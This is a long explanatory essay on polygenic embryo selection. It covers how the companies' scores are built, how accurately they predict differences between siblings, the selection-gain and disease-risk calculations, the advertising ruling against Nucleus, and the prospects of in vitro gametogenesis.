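In October 2025, Nucleus Genomics' *Genomics Goes Public* announced Origin, a family of nine "open-weight AI models" for IVF. Cordogan, Starr and colleagues (2025) use the more modest term "polygenic risk scores" in *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores*, a preprint whose authors include Nucleus's founder. The published weights of an "open-weight" chatbot are the billions of numbers inside its neural network. A standard polygenic score instead has one published weight per genetic variant, and anyone could apply these weights in a large enough spreadsheet.

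Most scores on sale appear to be sums of this kind. They can fairly be called "machine-learned", since a computer fits millions of weights to data and researchers check the result on new people. But they are additive, meaning that each copy of an allele changes the score by the same amount whatever other alleles the embryo has. An additive score therefore cannot represent a variant that raises the risk of a disease only in people who also carry a second variant.

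Neural networks can represent such interactions. Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, tested whether this makes their predictions more accurate, using 28 traits and data from 125,000 UK Biobank participants. They trained each network twice, once normally and once with the parts that allow interactions switched off. The full networks did about 7% better than the restricted ones but reached only about 93% of the accuracy of an ordinary additive score, even though the researchers had built that score's weights into the networks' input.

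Some of the apparent interactions in such studies are also false. Suppose a variant that affects the trait was not measured, but a neighbouring variant on each side was. People who carry both neighbouring alleles may be much more likely to carry the unmarked allele than people who carry only one. A network will then detect an interaction between the neighbours, even though the unmeasured variant has a purely additive effect. In simulations where every effect was additive, the full networks still outperformed the restricted ones by 3.7%.

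Interactions between variants may matter little for prediction even where they exist. When Kelemen and colleagues simulated a trait that depended entirely on combinations of four variants, the full networks beat the restricted ones by only about 10%. An additive model captures much of an interaction as an average effect. If a variant matters only in the half of people who carry another one, the model gives it roughly half the weight it would have if it mattered in everyone.

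The study is limited because 21 of its 28 traits were cancers, all its participants had European ancestry, and its networks trained on only 75,000 people. In *PRSformer*, Dibaeinia, German and colleagues argue that linear methods miss complex interactions, and present a network designed for data on more than a million people. *Modeling gene interactions in polygenic prediction via geometric deep learning* calculates a separate score for each gene, feeds these scores into a network that models how genes interact, and reports better disease prediction. For psychiatric disorders, however, *Deep learning-based polygenic scores enhance generalizability of psychiatric disorders prediction* found that networks had no significant advantage over a simpler model when combining several risk scores, though there were signs that the networks carried over better to new data. Networks may well predict some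 diseases better than the weighted sum as samples grow, but so far there is little reason to think that a company gains much accuracy by switching to a network.

### Predicting a trait without finding its causes

If the biobank had never measured variant A, the GWAS would give variant B a weight of 0.27 cm. Embryo 1 would score 0.27 instead of 0.30, and embryo 2 would still rank first. The score would still work because A and B lie on the same piece of chromosome and are nearly always inherited together. But editing B would not change the child's height. This also matters for the fifth premise, because anyone who hoped to undo generations of selection by heritable editing would have to know which variants to change, and a list of weights doesn't show that.

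A genetic variant that predicts a trait only because it is correlated with a causal variant predicts less well in populations where that correlation is weaker. The correlation depends on a population's history, and it might be 0.9 in Britain and 0.3 in Uganda. *Polygenic prediction of body mass index and obesity through the life course* (2025) built a score from data on up to 5.1 million people. The score explained 17.6% of the variation in body mass index among UK Biobank participants of European ancestry, but 2.2% among rural Ugandans. Different correlations probably explain only part of this gap, since diets and ways of life also differ.

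If two variants, A and B, always occur together in a population, no regression on data from that population can tell which one affects the trait, however many people it includes. Evidence about what each variant does in the body can help. AlphaGenome, a neural network from Google DeepMind, takes a stretch of a million DNA letters and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how active a gene is in a given tissue. Researchers run it once with each allele of a variant and compare the predictions. If swapping the allele at A changes a nearby gene's predicted activity and swapping the allele at B changes nothing, A is more likely to be the cause.

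In *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026), Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that AlphaGenome equalled or beat the best earlier models on 25 of 26 tests of predicting variants' effects. One test paired variants that change a gene's activity with variants at a similar distance from the gene that do not. A classifier using AlphaGenome's predictions ranked the variant that changes activity higher about 75% of the time, compared with 71% for the best previous model. The team also applied AlphaGenome to 18,537 groups of neighbouring variants from GWAS, each likely to contain a variant that affects the trait studied. For 49% of the groups, it confidently predicted whether at least one variant raises or lowers a nearby gene's activity. The figure fell to 11% under a stricter rule that gave more weight to the variants most likely to affect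 the trait.

Predicting a change in one gene's activity is not enough to predict a child's height. Avsec and colleagues say that this limits the model's use for complex traits, which also depend on development and environment. They had not tested it on individual people's whole genomes, where such models are known to be weak. It is more likely to contribute to embryo scores indirectly, by providing better functional annotations. In *Training Flexible Models of Genetic Variant Effects from Functional Annotations*, Amin, Potapczynski and Wilson (2025) trained neural networks to predict variants' effects from such annotations. Larger networks did better, but only when the training fully accounted for the correlations between neighbouring variants. The output of such a network could improve the score's weights, and the score would still be a sum.

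A better understanding of biology would not remove every misleading weight, because some alleles are associated with a trait only through the child's environment. Suppose parents with a certain allele tend to read more to their children, which improves the children's exam results. Children often inherit the allele too, so a GWAS of exam results will give it a positive weight even if it does nothing in the child. The weight helps predict which of two strangers will do better at school, but not which of a couple's two embryos would, because either child would grow up with the same parents.

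## How well the scores tell siblings apart

A couple choosing among embryos needs to know a score's within-family accuracy, meaning how well it predicts differences between full siblings. Yujing Lin, a doctoral student at King's College London, points out in *What do polygenic scores really predict?* (2026) that most studies instead compare unrelated people, whose differences are often easier to predict.

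Here are four invented children from two families:

| | Score | IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Family A, older child | +1 | 110 |
| Family A, younger child | +2 | 113 |
| Family B, older child | −2 | 88 |
| Family B, younger child | −1 | 91 |

Across all four children, the line of best fit rises by 6.9 IQ points for each unit of score. Within either family, a one-unit difference in score goes with a difference of only 3 points. If the parents in family A have two embryos whose scores are one unit apart, they should expect the children's IQs to differ by 3 points, because both children would grow up in family A.

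### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Part of the gap between 3 and 6.9 could come from the home, through what geneticists call indirect genetic effects. In these, a relative's DNA affects a child through the child's surroundings, as when parents with a particular allele are more likely to read to their children.

Ancestry can also inflate a score's accuracy among unrelated people, as in the earlier example of the well-fed northerners. It doesn't do this between two sisters, who have the same ancestors and probably grew up on the same diet.

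Assortative mating, the tendency of people to have children with partners like themselves, is a less obvious reason GWAS estimates can be too high for comparing siblings. If tall people usually have children with tall people, a child who inherits a height-raising allele from the mother is more likely than average to inherit others from the father. When a GWAS examines the mother's allele on its own, the estimated effect will include some of the effect of the father's alleles. This link breaks among siblings, because they have the same parents and each child inherits the mother's alleles independently of the father's.

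All three problems are worse for some traits than for others. Lin, Procopio and colleagues write in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* that, among behavioural traits, scores predict cognitive and educational traits best, and that these traits also have the strongest evidence of such family-level effects. People choose partners by education more than by arthritis risk, and educated parents give their children many things besides DNA.

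### How sibling studies work

The standard method gives every family its own baseline:

$$y_{if} = \alpha_f + \delta S_{if} + e_{if}$$

Here $y_{if}$ is the trait of child $i$ in family $f$, $S_{if}$ is the child's score, and $\alpha_f$ is the family's baseline, which accounts for everything that siblings share, including their parents' income and ancestry. The slope $\delta$ is the difference in the trait that goes with one extra unit of score between siblings. Researchers then fit the same data with a single baseline for everyone, which gives a slope $\beta$ among strangers. The ratio $\delta/\beta$ is the fraction of the score's effect that remains within families. In the invented example, it is 3/6.9, or 0.43.

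Chance decides which of a parent's two copies each child inherits, so the comparison resembles a randomised trial. Researchers therefore read $\delta$ as a direct genetic effect, meaning an effect of the child's own alleles. A direct effect can still depend on the environment. For example, a child whose alleles make them enjoy books may ask for more of them and learn more as a result. This counts as a direct effect of those alleles, though they would probably not have it in a country without books.

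Scores for educational attainment, usually measured as years of schooling, lose much of their predictive power within families. The best scores explain about 14% of the differences between unrelated people, according to Lin and colleagues. When they compared siblings, they found that about half the predictive power for cognitive and educational outcomes came from differences between families. Scores for height and body mass index lost less.

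Halving a score's correlation with a trait cuts the variance it explains to a quarter. A score that explains 14% of the variance in schooling has a correlation of 0.37 with it. If that correlation is halved to about 0.19, the score explains only 3.5%.

### Herasight's score for intelligence

The most detailed evidence that an intelligence score can do better comes from Herasight, a company that sells one. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) evaluates CogPGT, the company's score for general cognitive ability, the broad ability that IQ tests try to measure. Herasight funded the work, and every author works for the company and owns shares in it.

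Herasight trained the score mainly on a short reasoning test that 182,276 UK Biobank participants had taken, and added GWAS results for related traits. It left out educational attainment because scores based on it had performed poorly within families. It also kept UK Biobank's siblings out of its own training data so that it could test the score on them. These siblings provided 4,642 adult pairs with the necessary data. A further 736 pairs, including non-identical twins, came from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study of American children, who were 9 or 10 years old when they took a set of ten tests.

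| | UK Biobank | ABCD |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling pairs | 4,642 | 736 |
| Correlation among strangers, as measured | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Correlation within families, as measured | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Reliability of the test | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Correlation within families, corrected for reliability | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Correlation within families, from a model of several tests | 0.44 | 0.44 |

In UK Biobank, 88% of the effect survived within families, with a margin of error from about 78% to 97%. The ABCD figure was 96%, but with so few pairs the true figure could be anywhere above about 70%. Lin and colleagues found that only half the effect survived, which is outside both ranges. Leaving out educational attainment may explain much of the difference, since a score trained on schooling reflects homes and marriages as well as the child. Lin and colleagues also studied people from childhood to early adulthood,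 whereas most of Herasight's pairs were middle-aged or older.

Other choices in the analysis made little difference. When Herasight adjusted for inferred parental scores instead of giving each family its own baseline, the effect was 85% as large. The paper also argues that its UK Biobank figure is probably too low because volunteers tend to be better educated and more able than average. If both siblings volunteered, the lower-scoring one probably had some other advantage, which narrows the gap between them.

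### What the correction for measurement error assumes

The UK Biobank test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. People who take it twice often get different results, so even a perfect genetic score could not predict the results perfectly. The reliability of 0.61 is the correlation between the two attempts. The usual correction divides the measured correlation by the square root of the reliability:

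$$\frac{0.355}{\sqrt{0.607}} = 0.456$$

The result is an estimate of how well the score would predict ability if a test could measure ability without error.

This correction works only if the errors are random. A bad night's sleep before the test causes a random error, but a genetic tendency to panic in tests does not, because it would affect the person both times. The estimate of the test's reliability must also be accurate. Herasight calculated a reliability of 0.647 from 29,879 people who had taken the test twice, which lowers the corrected correlation from 0.456 to 0.44.

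A more serious assumption is that whatever stays the same between the two attempts is general ability. Someone who is unusually quick with numbers but average at everything else would do well both times. If the genetic score partly predicts a talent for this kind of question, the correction will exaggerate how well it predicts intelligence as a whole. Herasight addressed this by modeling what several different tests have in common. This gave a within-family correlation of 0.44 in both groups, so the assumption has made little difference so far.

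The corrected figure is the better guide to ability, because an embryo's DNA affects the child's ability, not the child's luck on the day of a test. But the measured figure is the only one observed directly. Squaring gives 13% for the measured figure and 19% for the corrected one, so an advertiser can make a score sound about 50% better by quoting only the 19%.

Outsiders can't fully check these results. Herasight withheld the score's weights and the details of how it built them, citing commercial reasons. One of the paper's three reviewers recommended rejecting it unless the company disclosed them. Herasight also built a second score from published GWAS results using LDpred2, and reports that the main findings held. Anyone with access to the biobank could repeat that part.

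### Accuracy in other populations

CogPGT was trained on data from people of European ancestry. In ABCD, its effect was 66% as large among African American children as among European Americans, and 89% as large among Hispanic children. The paper reports 59% for East Asian children and 88% for South Asian children, but those groups had only 136 and 42 members, so both estimates are very rough.

These percentages apply to correlations, so a correlation 66% as large explains only 44% (0.66 squared) as much of the variance. All of these comparisons are also between unrelated people. The data include too few non-European sibling pairs to tell us much about how well the score would rank an African American couple's embryos, although it would probably rank them less well than a European American couple's.

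### Nucleus's Origin and Vitruvian

In a preprint supporting Nucleus's Origin models, Cordogan and colleagues tested scores for nine diseases: type 1 and type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure, coronary artery disease, rheumatoid arthritis, endometriosis, Alzheimer's disease, breast cancer and prostate cancer. Nucleus's founder is an author, as is Nathan Treff, the Genomic Prediction scientist who had given the press that company's screening figures. The GWAS data came from about 1.5 million people, and the sibling test included 40,872 siblings from 18,840 families.

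Disease scores need a slightly different measure, because a person either has diabetes or doesn't. Geneticists assume that everyone has an underlying liability to the disease, that liability follows a bell curve, and that people above some threshold become ill. They then measure how much of the variance in liability the score explains. Origin's best result was for type 2 diabetes, at 22.9%. Herasight's disease paper, *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks*, reports 21% for the same disease. The difference is too small to tell which company has the better score, especially as each ran its own test.

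For eight of Origin's nine diseases, the scores performed about as well among siblings as among strangers. This is plausible, since marriage and parents' schooling are less closely tied to these diseases than to exam results. But the same result can also appear when there are too few cases to detect a loss in performance. For example, Herasight's analysis of up to 17,661 sets of UK Biobank siblings included only 461 people with Alzheimer's disease, partly because most participants were still too young to have developed it.

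Cordogan and colleagues also report that the scores kept significant predictive power in non-European groups in All of Us, a large American biobank. "Significant" here means that the association is unlikely to be a fluke, but a score can lose most of its accuracy and still be significant. Nucleus published Origin's weights, so independent researchers with the right data can measure how much accuracy it loses in these groups.

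Vitruvian followed in September 2026 and covers intelligence. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company's technical document describes a model that uses about 7 million variants and was tested on about 40,000 UK Biobank siblings of European ancestry. The model explained about 19% of the variation in their cognitive ability. The advertised gap of 14 IQ points between the best and worst of ten embryos is an estimate calculated from this accuracy.

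A score that explains 19% of the variance in a trait has a correlation of 0.44 with it, the same as Herasight's corrected figure. If Nucleus also corrected for measurement error, the two scores are about equally accurate. If it didn't, the right comparison is with Herasight's uncorrected 13%, and Nucleus would have a large lead. A lead that large would be surprising, because both companies depend heavily on the same biobank and the same short test. Many of Nucleus's 40,000 siblings may also have contributed little to the evaluation of intelligence, since Herasight found only 4,642 UK Biobank pairs with the reasoning test results it needed.

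Infovaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026), an article on a Spanish Catholic news site, reports another objection to the calculation, from the computational biologist Lior Pachter. He argues that one of Nucleus's headline figures, 10.8 IQ points, depends on the assumption that people do not tend to pair up with partners of similar intelligence. He says this assumption is false for cognitive traits and contradicts the scientific paper behind the calculation.

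Pachter's objection is about how widely embryos differ. Siblings have half the population's variance in a score only if partners' scores are unrelated. If partners' scores had instead correlated at 0.2 (an invented figure) for many generations, families would differ more from one another, and only 40% of the variance would remain among siblings. The spread among a couple's embryos would then be about 11% narrower than Nucleus assumed, and the estimate would fall from 10.8 points to 9.7. The objection is fair, but on these numbers it lowers the estimate only modestly.

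### A test from outside the companies

Few researchers without a product to sell have tested disease scores on both siblings and embryos. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for breast cancer at a fertility hospital in Changsha, China. The researchers declared no conflicts of interest.

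The study compared 74 women who had had breast cancer with 110 of their sisters who had not. The unaffected sisters had to be older than the affected ones had been at diagnosis, which makes it less likely that they had not fallen ill yet. None of the women carried a known high-risk mutation. The best of the three published scores tested used 263 variants, with weights adjusted for East Asian women. It ranked the woman with cancer higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margin of error runs from 52% to 68%.

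The score was more useful at the top of the range. Women in the highest tenth had about four times the odds of breast cancer of the other women, though with so few women the true figure could be anywhere from 1.7 to 9.6. The study is also a less strict test of within-family accuracy than the companies' studies, because it appears to have compared all the affected women with all the unaffected women, instead of comparing each woman only with her own sister.

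Wang and colleagues then applied the same score to 1,722 embryos from 310 IVF cycles. The couples had come to the hospital to avoid a serious single-gene disease, and nobody used the scores to choose an embryo. In a typical cycle, the highest and lowest embryos were about 25 percentile points apart. The team simulated picking the embryo with the lowest breast cancer score instead of the best-looking one. The chosen embryo ranked about 12 percentile points lower on average, or 10 when the simulation excluded embryos with the wrong number of chromosomes. A drop from the 55th to the 45th percentile changes a woman's risk only slightly.

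Embryos' scores depended heavily on their parents' scores. When both parents were in the top fifth for risk, 71% of their embryos were too, and fewer than 2% were in the bottom fifth. So the couples with the most reason to want a low-risk embryo were the least likely to have one. In families with a harmful *BRCA1* or *BRCA2* variant, whether an embryo carried the variant mattered far more than its polygenic score.

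A 263-variant score is small by current standards, and these results don't show that a score with millions of variants would do as badly. But couples often have few embryos to choose from, whatever the score. Only 55% of the hospital's single-gene cycles produced three or more embryos fit for transfer, and among couples who came for chromosome testing the figure was 28%. Ten healthy embryos, the starting point for some calculations, is therefore an unusually large number.

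### The ruling on Nucleus's advertisements

In late 2025, Nucleus covered a New York subway station with advertisements, including the claim that IQ is 50% genetic. Even if this is a fair estimate of heritability, it does not measure how much of the genetic variation in IQ a score can detect, or how much of that variation occurs between two embryos of the same couple.

On 11 September 2026, the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some claims about its IVF+ service. According to Radar Digital, the division concluded that the company's evidence did not show that it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. The division also objected to advertisements implying that Nucleus could reliably predict height, eye colour, hair colour and individual differences in disease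 risk. Its recommendations are not court orders. Nucleus disagreed and announced an appeal.

A better score of the current kind probably would not overturn the finding on IQ. If scores and ability had a within-family correlation of 0.44 and both followed bell curves, the highest-scoring of ten embryos would be the most intelligent about a quarter of the time, compared with a tenth of the time if the couple chose at random. With five embryos, it would be the most intelligent a little under 40% of the time, compared with 20%. A company could truthfully advertise that it improves the odds, but a claim to identify the most intelligent embryo would usually be wrong in either case.

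Advertising decisions are also a weak substitute for scientific standards. A Live Science article (2026) argues that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before parents use it to choose embryos, and that companies have little obligation to reveal which studies their products rely on.

### No selected child has grown up

Genomic Prediction announced the first baby born after polygenic screening in 2021, so the oldest of these children are still in primary school. Nobody knows yet whether they will have less heart disease at 60. Wang and colleagues want studies that follow such children for many years before clinics offer the tests routinely.

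Herasight replies that sibling studies already show that its scores work for their intended purpose. This reasonably answers much of the objection, because adult siblings differ genetically by chance, as a couple's embryos do. If a score predicted which sibling would do better on a test across 4,642 pairs, it should have some success with new pairs.

But the reply covers only what adult siblings and embryos have in common. The adults gave blood or saliva, while a laboratory has to reconstruct an embryo's DNA from a few cells. The evidence on how well that works comes from a handful of families. A follow-up study would also catch mistakes that no sibling study can, such as a laboratory mixing up two samples.

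### The world the child will live in

Ralph Porneso (2026), a doctoral researcher at the University of Oslo, raises a different objection in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*. A score's weights reflect the people and the period that supplied the data. He imagines a GWAS of educational achievement among women in the 16th century and argues that its weights would predict nothing about women today. UK Biobank's participants were mostly born between the late 1930s and 1970. By the time a child born in 2027 turns 50, diets, schools and medicines may have changed a great deal.

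Herasight's ABCD results are the best available evidence on whether a score still works in a different generation and environment. A score trained mainly on data from older British adults predicted differences between American siblings about two generations younger, and the measured correlation was no lower. Among more than 5,000 children of European ancestry, the company also found no sign that the score worked differently depending on parents' education, family income or conflict at home. It acknowledges that this finding applies only to the range of environments such families usually experience.

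The answer is weaker for diseases, which depend more on particular habits and treatments. Suppose that half of a score for lung cancer consists of alleles that make people more likely to smoke. If nobody smokes in 2077, that half of the score will be useless. A cheap drug that prevented type 2 diabetes would make an embryo's diabetes score nearly irrelevant, even if the score was accurate in 2026. Porneso's 16th-century example is extreme, but parents are buying forecasts for the second half of this century, and no biobank has data from that period.

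### Predicting an average and predicting a child

Porneso also observes that people with top scores often have average traits, and people with low scores sometimes have high ones. He estimates that trait scores explain about 10% of the variance on average. The stronger intelligence scores explain nearly twice as much after correction, but the pattern remains. If the within-family correlation is 0.44 and siblings' abilities correlate 0.5, parents who chose the higher-scoring of two siblings would get the more able one about 65% of the time and the less able one about 35% of the time.

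Supporters can accept this, because a couple who would otherwise choose at random lose nothing in expected ability by using a score that is right 65% of the time. This assumes that the test is safe and the score doesn't shift other traits in a direction they dislike. Whether the improvement justifies the price, or an extra round of IVF, depends on how large the improvement is.

The weakness of individual predictions matters much less for the scores' effect on a whole population. If a million couples choose by the same score, some will get a much less able child than they expected and others a much more able one, but these errors will largely cancel out. The average will still move by about as much as the within-family accuracy implies. A changed environment is a bigger threat to the forecast, because it can make the score wrong in the same direction for all million children.

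## How much choosing among embryos changes a child

The selection gain is the expected difference in a trait between the chosen embryo and an average embryo of the same couple. It depends on how much the trait varies, how much of that variation the score explains, and how many embryos the couple have.

### The formula, and what Nucleus's 14 points mean

If a trait has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a score explains a share $R^2$ of its variance, the score's predictions have a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{R^2}$ across the population. The variance among siblings is half as large, so the predictions for one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{R^2/2}$.

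The other ingredient is how far the best of $n$ embryos stands above the average, in standard deviations. For a bell curve, this is

$$E_n = \int z \; n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

Here $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the curve at $z$, and $\Phi(z)^{n-1}$ is the probability that the other $n-1$ embryos all fall below $z$. The factor $n$ is there because any of the embryos could be the best one. The result is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The gain is then

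$$G = E_n \times \sigma\sqrt{R^2/2}$$

Vitruvian, the Nucleus model for intelligence, explains about 19% of the variance. Nucleus measured this on siblings, so the figure needs no further discount for the effects of home or ancestry. The predictions for one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 15 × √(0.19/2), or about 4.6 IQ points. The best of ten should therefore beat the average embryo by 1.54 × 4.6, or about 7.1 points. The worst should fall as far below the average, about 14.2 points behind the best. Radar Digital gives the company's own figures as 7.2 and 14.3, which are almost the same.

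A couple would gain the advertised 14.3 points only if they would otherwise have transferred their worst embryo. Without a score, they would in effect choose at random with respect to IQ, so they could expect an average embryo. Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, obscured this difference when he announced that the model could "optimise" an embryo's DNA by up to 14 IQ points, as Infovaticana reported. Komando cites an outside analysis that put the real advantage closer to 5 points. The formula gives 5.4 points for five embryos, so that analysis may have assumed a smaller batch.

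### When transfers fail

The formula assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a child, but many transfers fail. A couple whose best embryo fails will move on to the second, then the third. They therefore end up with the best of the embryos capable of leading to a birth. If half would fail, choosing among ten embryos gives only about the same gain as choosing among five that would all succeed. The table shows how much this reduces the gain from a score that explains 19% of the variance in IQ.

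| Embryos | Gain if the first transfer works | Gain if each transfer has a 50% chance | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 points | 0.9 points | 5.2 points |
| 5 | 5.4 points | 3.0 points | 10.8 points |
| 10 | 7.1 points | 5.2 points | 14.2 points |

Five embryos is a more realistic number than ten. Treff, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Polygenic Disease Relative Risk Reduction*, reported on 24 consecutive cases at Genomic Prediction, the company where all but one of the researchers worked. The women's average age was 34.5. The couples had 181 embryos, and 114 of these, just under five per couple, had the normal number of chromosomes. If each transfer had a 50% chance of success, a typical couple in that group could expect to gain about 3 IQ points. A second round of IVF that brought five embryos up to ten would add about 2 more.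 Older women have much worse prospects, since fewer than 4% of IVF cycles lead to a birth in women over 42.

All these figures are averages. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, about a quarter of the children chosen as the best of ten would still be less intelligent than the average child the couple could have had. A gain of 7 points is almost half a standard deviation, but smaller than the typical difference between two siblings.

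The gain would also be smaller if couples tend to resemble each other genetically, which was Lior Pachter's objection to Nucleus's calculation. How much this matters depends on why partners are alike. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical blog post, explains that when people choose partners for the trait itself, their embryos differ less from one another. If they choose partners for something that isn't inherited, such as a kind of social class that genes do not affect, the spread among embryos doesn't change. Researchers still dispute which of these explains why partners resemble each other in behavioural traits. If the spread were 11% narrower, as in the earlier example of partners whose scores correlate at 0.2, the gain from ten embryos would fall from 7.1 points to 6.3.

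### How the estimates have grown

The best-known early estimate was much lower. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated that choosing an embryo with the scores then available would add about 2.5 cm to a child's height or 2.5 points to their IQ. They also examined large families with adult children and found that the child with the highest height score was usually not the tallest.

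*Embryo selection*, a long cost-benefit analysis by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, reached a similar figure for the same period. Choosing from ten embryos with the best score available in 2016 would gain about 3 IQ points. Common variants appeared to explain at least 33% of the variance in measured intelligence, so Gwern estimated a ceiling of about 9 points for a perfect score built from them. By Nucleus's figures, companies have now closed most of the gap between those two estimates.

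Alex Young, a geneticist at Herasight, said in Manifold's *Embryo Selection and Frontier Genomics with Dr. Alex Young* that the papers of 2018 and 2019 were too pessimistic, because anyone could see that larger datasets would produce better scores. He has a commercial interest, but he was right that the scores would improve. Karavani's team described the scores of 2019 correctly, but that improvement made their paper's title outdated.

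The gain grows with the square root of $R^2$, so doubling the variance a score explains raises the gain by only 41%. Going from five embryos to ten raises it by 32%, and going from ten to twenty raises it by 21%. A couple with five or more embryos would therefore gain more from a score that explains twice as much variance than from twice as many embryos.

People who haven't seen these numbers may expect larger effects. A press release from the Uehiro Oxford Institute (2026) describes a survey in which 61% of respondents were open to testing for non-medical traits. It also cautions that the survey's scenarios greatly overstated how accurate prediction is within families, so the real gains on behavioural traits would be much smaller than respondents had in mind.

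### Why small changes matter more for disease

For a disease, the gain is a lower risk of becoming ill. Calculating it takes the same assumption as measuring a disease score's accuracy, that people become ill once their liability passes a threshold. Geneticists call this the liability threshold model. In units where liability has a standard deviation of 1,

$$\text{liability} = s + e, \qquad P(\text{ill}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t - s}{\sqrt{1 - R^2}}\right)$$

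where $s$ is the part the score predicts, $e$ is everything else, and $t$ is the threshold. A disease that affects 5% of people has a threshold of 1.64. If the score explains 10% of the variance in liability, someone with an average score has a risk of 4.1%. Someone whose score is one standard deviation above average has a risk of 8.1%, and someone one standard deviation below has a risk of 1.9%.

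*Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) uses this model to compare two ways of choosing among five embryos. In the first, the couple reject any embryo in the top 2% of risk and pick at random from the rest. For scores that explain 10% of the variance or less, this lowers the child's risk by less than a tenth. Even with a score that explains 30%, it lowers the risk of a disease that affects 5% of people by 9%.

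This cautious rule has so little effect because it rarely changes which embryo a couple chooses. At least nine couples in ten would have no embryo in the top 2%, and most people who become ill don't have extreme scores. In Genomic Prediction's 24 cases, its 2% cut-off flagged only ten of the 114 normal embryos, and four of those ten came from a single family with a close relative who was already ill. Most of the other couples would have learned only that all their embryos were "normal risk".

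In the second strategy, the couple choose the embryo with the lowest score, even if none of the others has an unusually high one. With a score that explains 10% of the variance, this can roughly halve the risk of a disease that affects up to 5% of people. With only two embryos, the reduction is about 20% in many scenarios. The team checked the model by simulating embryos from the real genomes of people with and without schizophrenia or Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, and found reductions of up to about 45% with five embryos.

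Selecting embryos by a score could barely change a child's IQ and yet halve the risk of a disease, because most people who become ill are only just over the threshold of liability. Lencz and colleagues illustrate this with an invented disease, defined as having an IQ below 70. About a third of the people below 70 are within 2.5 points of the line. If selection raised everyone's IQ by 2.5 points, they would cross it, and the "disease" would become about a third less common.

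The example also shows a weakness in the model. Someone who moves from an IQ of 69 to 71 loses the diagnosis but hardly changes. Lencz and colleagues accept that if a disease is really a continuum and doctors have set a somewhat arbitrary cutoff, preventing a case may do less good than it sounds. This applies more to high blood pressure than to breast cancer.

Treff and colleagues tested the lowest-risk strategy on 11,883 pairs of real siblings from UK Biobank. They combined 11 disease scores into one index and compared the sibling with the better index with a sibling picked at random. The better-scoring siblings had lower rates of all 11 diseases. The differences for diabetes, high blood pressure and heart disease were too large to attribute to chance. But those for melanoma and testicular cancer could easily be due to chance, so the data don't fully support the claim of a reduction in all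 11.

### Half of a small risk

Schizophrenia affects at most 1% of people. Lencz and colleagues estimate that using a score that explains 8% of the variance to choose the lowest-risk of five embryos would cut the child's risk by 52%. That is the relative reduction, which compares the new risk with the old one. The absolute reduction, which is the difference between the two risks, is about half a percentage point, so the child's chance of avoiding schizophrenia would rise from 99% to about 99.5%. Around 200 couples would have to choose this way to prevent one case.

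Type 2 diabetes is far more common, affecting more than 20% of Americans at some point. Selecting with a score that explains 17% of the variance gives a smaller relative reduction, 43%, but an absolute reduction of more than 8 percentage points. About 12 couples would have to choose this way to prevent one case.

Companies can quote either the relative or the absolute reduction in risk, whichever sounds better. Nucleus Genomics told couples with five embryos to expect a risk reduction of more than 50% in common diseases like Alzheimer's, diabetes and cancers. This is plausible for type 2 diabetes, where Nucleus's score explains 22.9% of the variance and the threshold model predicts a fall in risk from 20% to about 10%. With two embryos, the risk would fall only to about 15%. According to the SSC Podcast (2025), Genomic Prediction described its own diabetes test more helpfully, saying that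 choosing from five embryos would lower a 30% risk to 20%.

Embryo selection can reduce a child's risk more in absolute terms when one parent has the disease. If a disease affects 5% of people and has a heritability of 40%, having one affected parent raises a child's risk to 10%. Choosing from five embryos using a score that explains 10% of the variance lowers that risk to 5.8%, close to the 5% in the general population.

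Lencz and colleagues treat their estimates as upper limits, because they assume that a score works as well within families as outside them and that every embryo could become a child. They also consider screening for only one disease. A couple who screen for ten diseases at once will usually get a smaller reduction in each, because the embryo with the lowest risk of diabetes is unlikely to have the lowest risk of the other nine.

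*What's the use?* (Fletcher, Wu and Lu, 2021), a commentary published alongside the study, argues from the same results that screening isn't very useful. It says most Americans accept genetic technology for avoiding disease but dislike using it to pick the "best" child. Parents would then favour rejecting high-risk embryos, which barely works, and refuse to use rankings, which work better. This is a guess based on attitudes to gene editing. A couple who choose the embryo with the lowest risk of diabetes could easily see that as avoiding disease, and companies already sell rankings to such couples.

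### Making far more embryos

Having many more embryos to choose from would increase the gain even if the scores did not improve. In vitro gametogenesis (IVG), which makes eggs or sperm from ordinary body cells such as skin cells, could provide them. A laboratory would turn the cells into stem cells, then into eggs, and fertilise as many as the couple wanted. The woman would not need hormone injections or surgery to collect eggs.

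In 2016, Katsuhiko Hayashi's team in Japan reported healthy mouse pups from eggs grown from skin cells. This has proved much harder with human cells, and by late 2025 no laboratory had reported a usable human egg grown entirely from body cells. That September, a team at Oregon Health & Science University described a partial alternative. They put the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs, made the eggs discard about half of the chromosomes, and fertilised them. Most of the resulting embryos soon stopped growing, and the rest had abnormal chromosomes. Each attempt also uses up a donated egg, so the method couldn't supply thousands of embryos.

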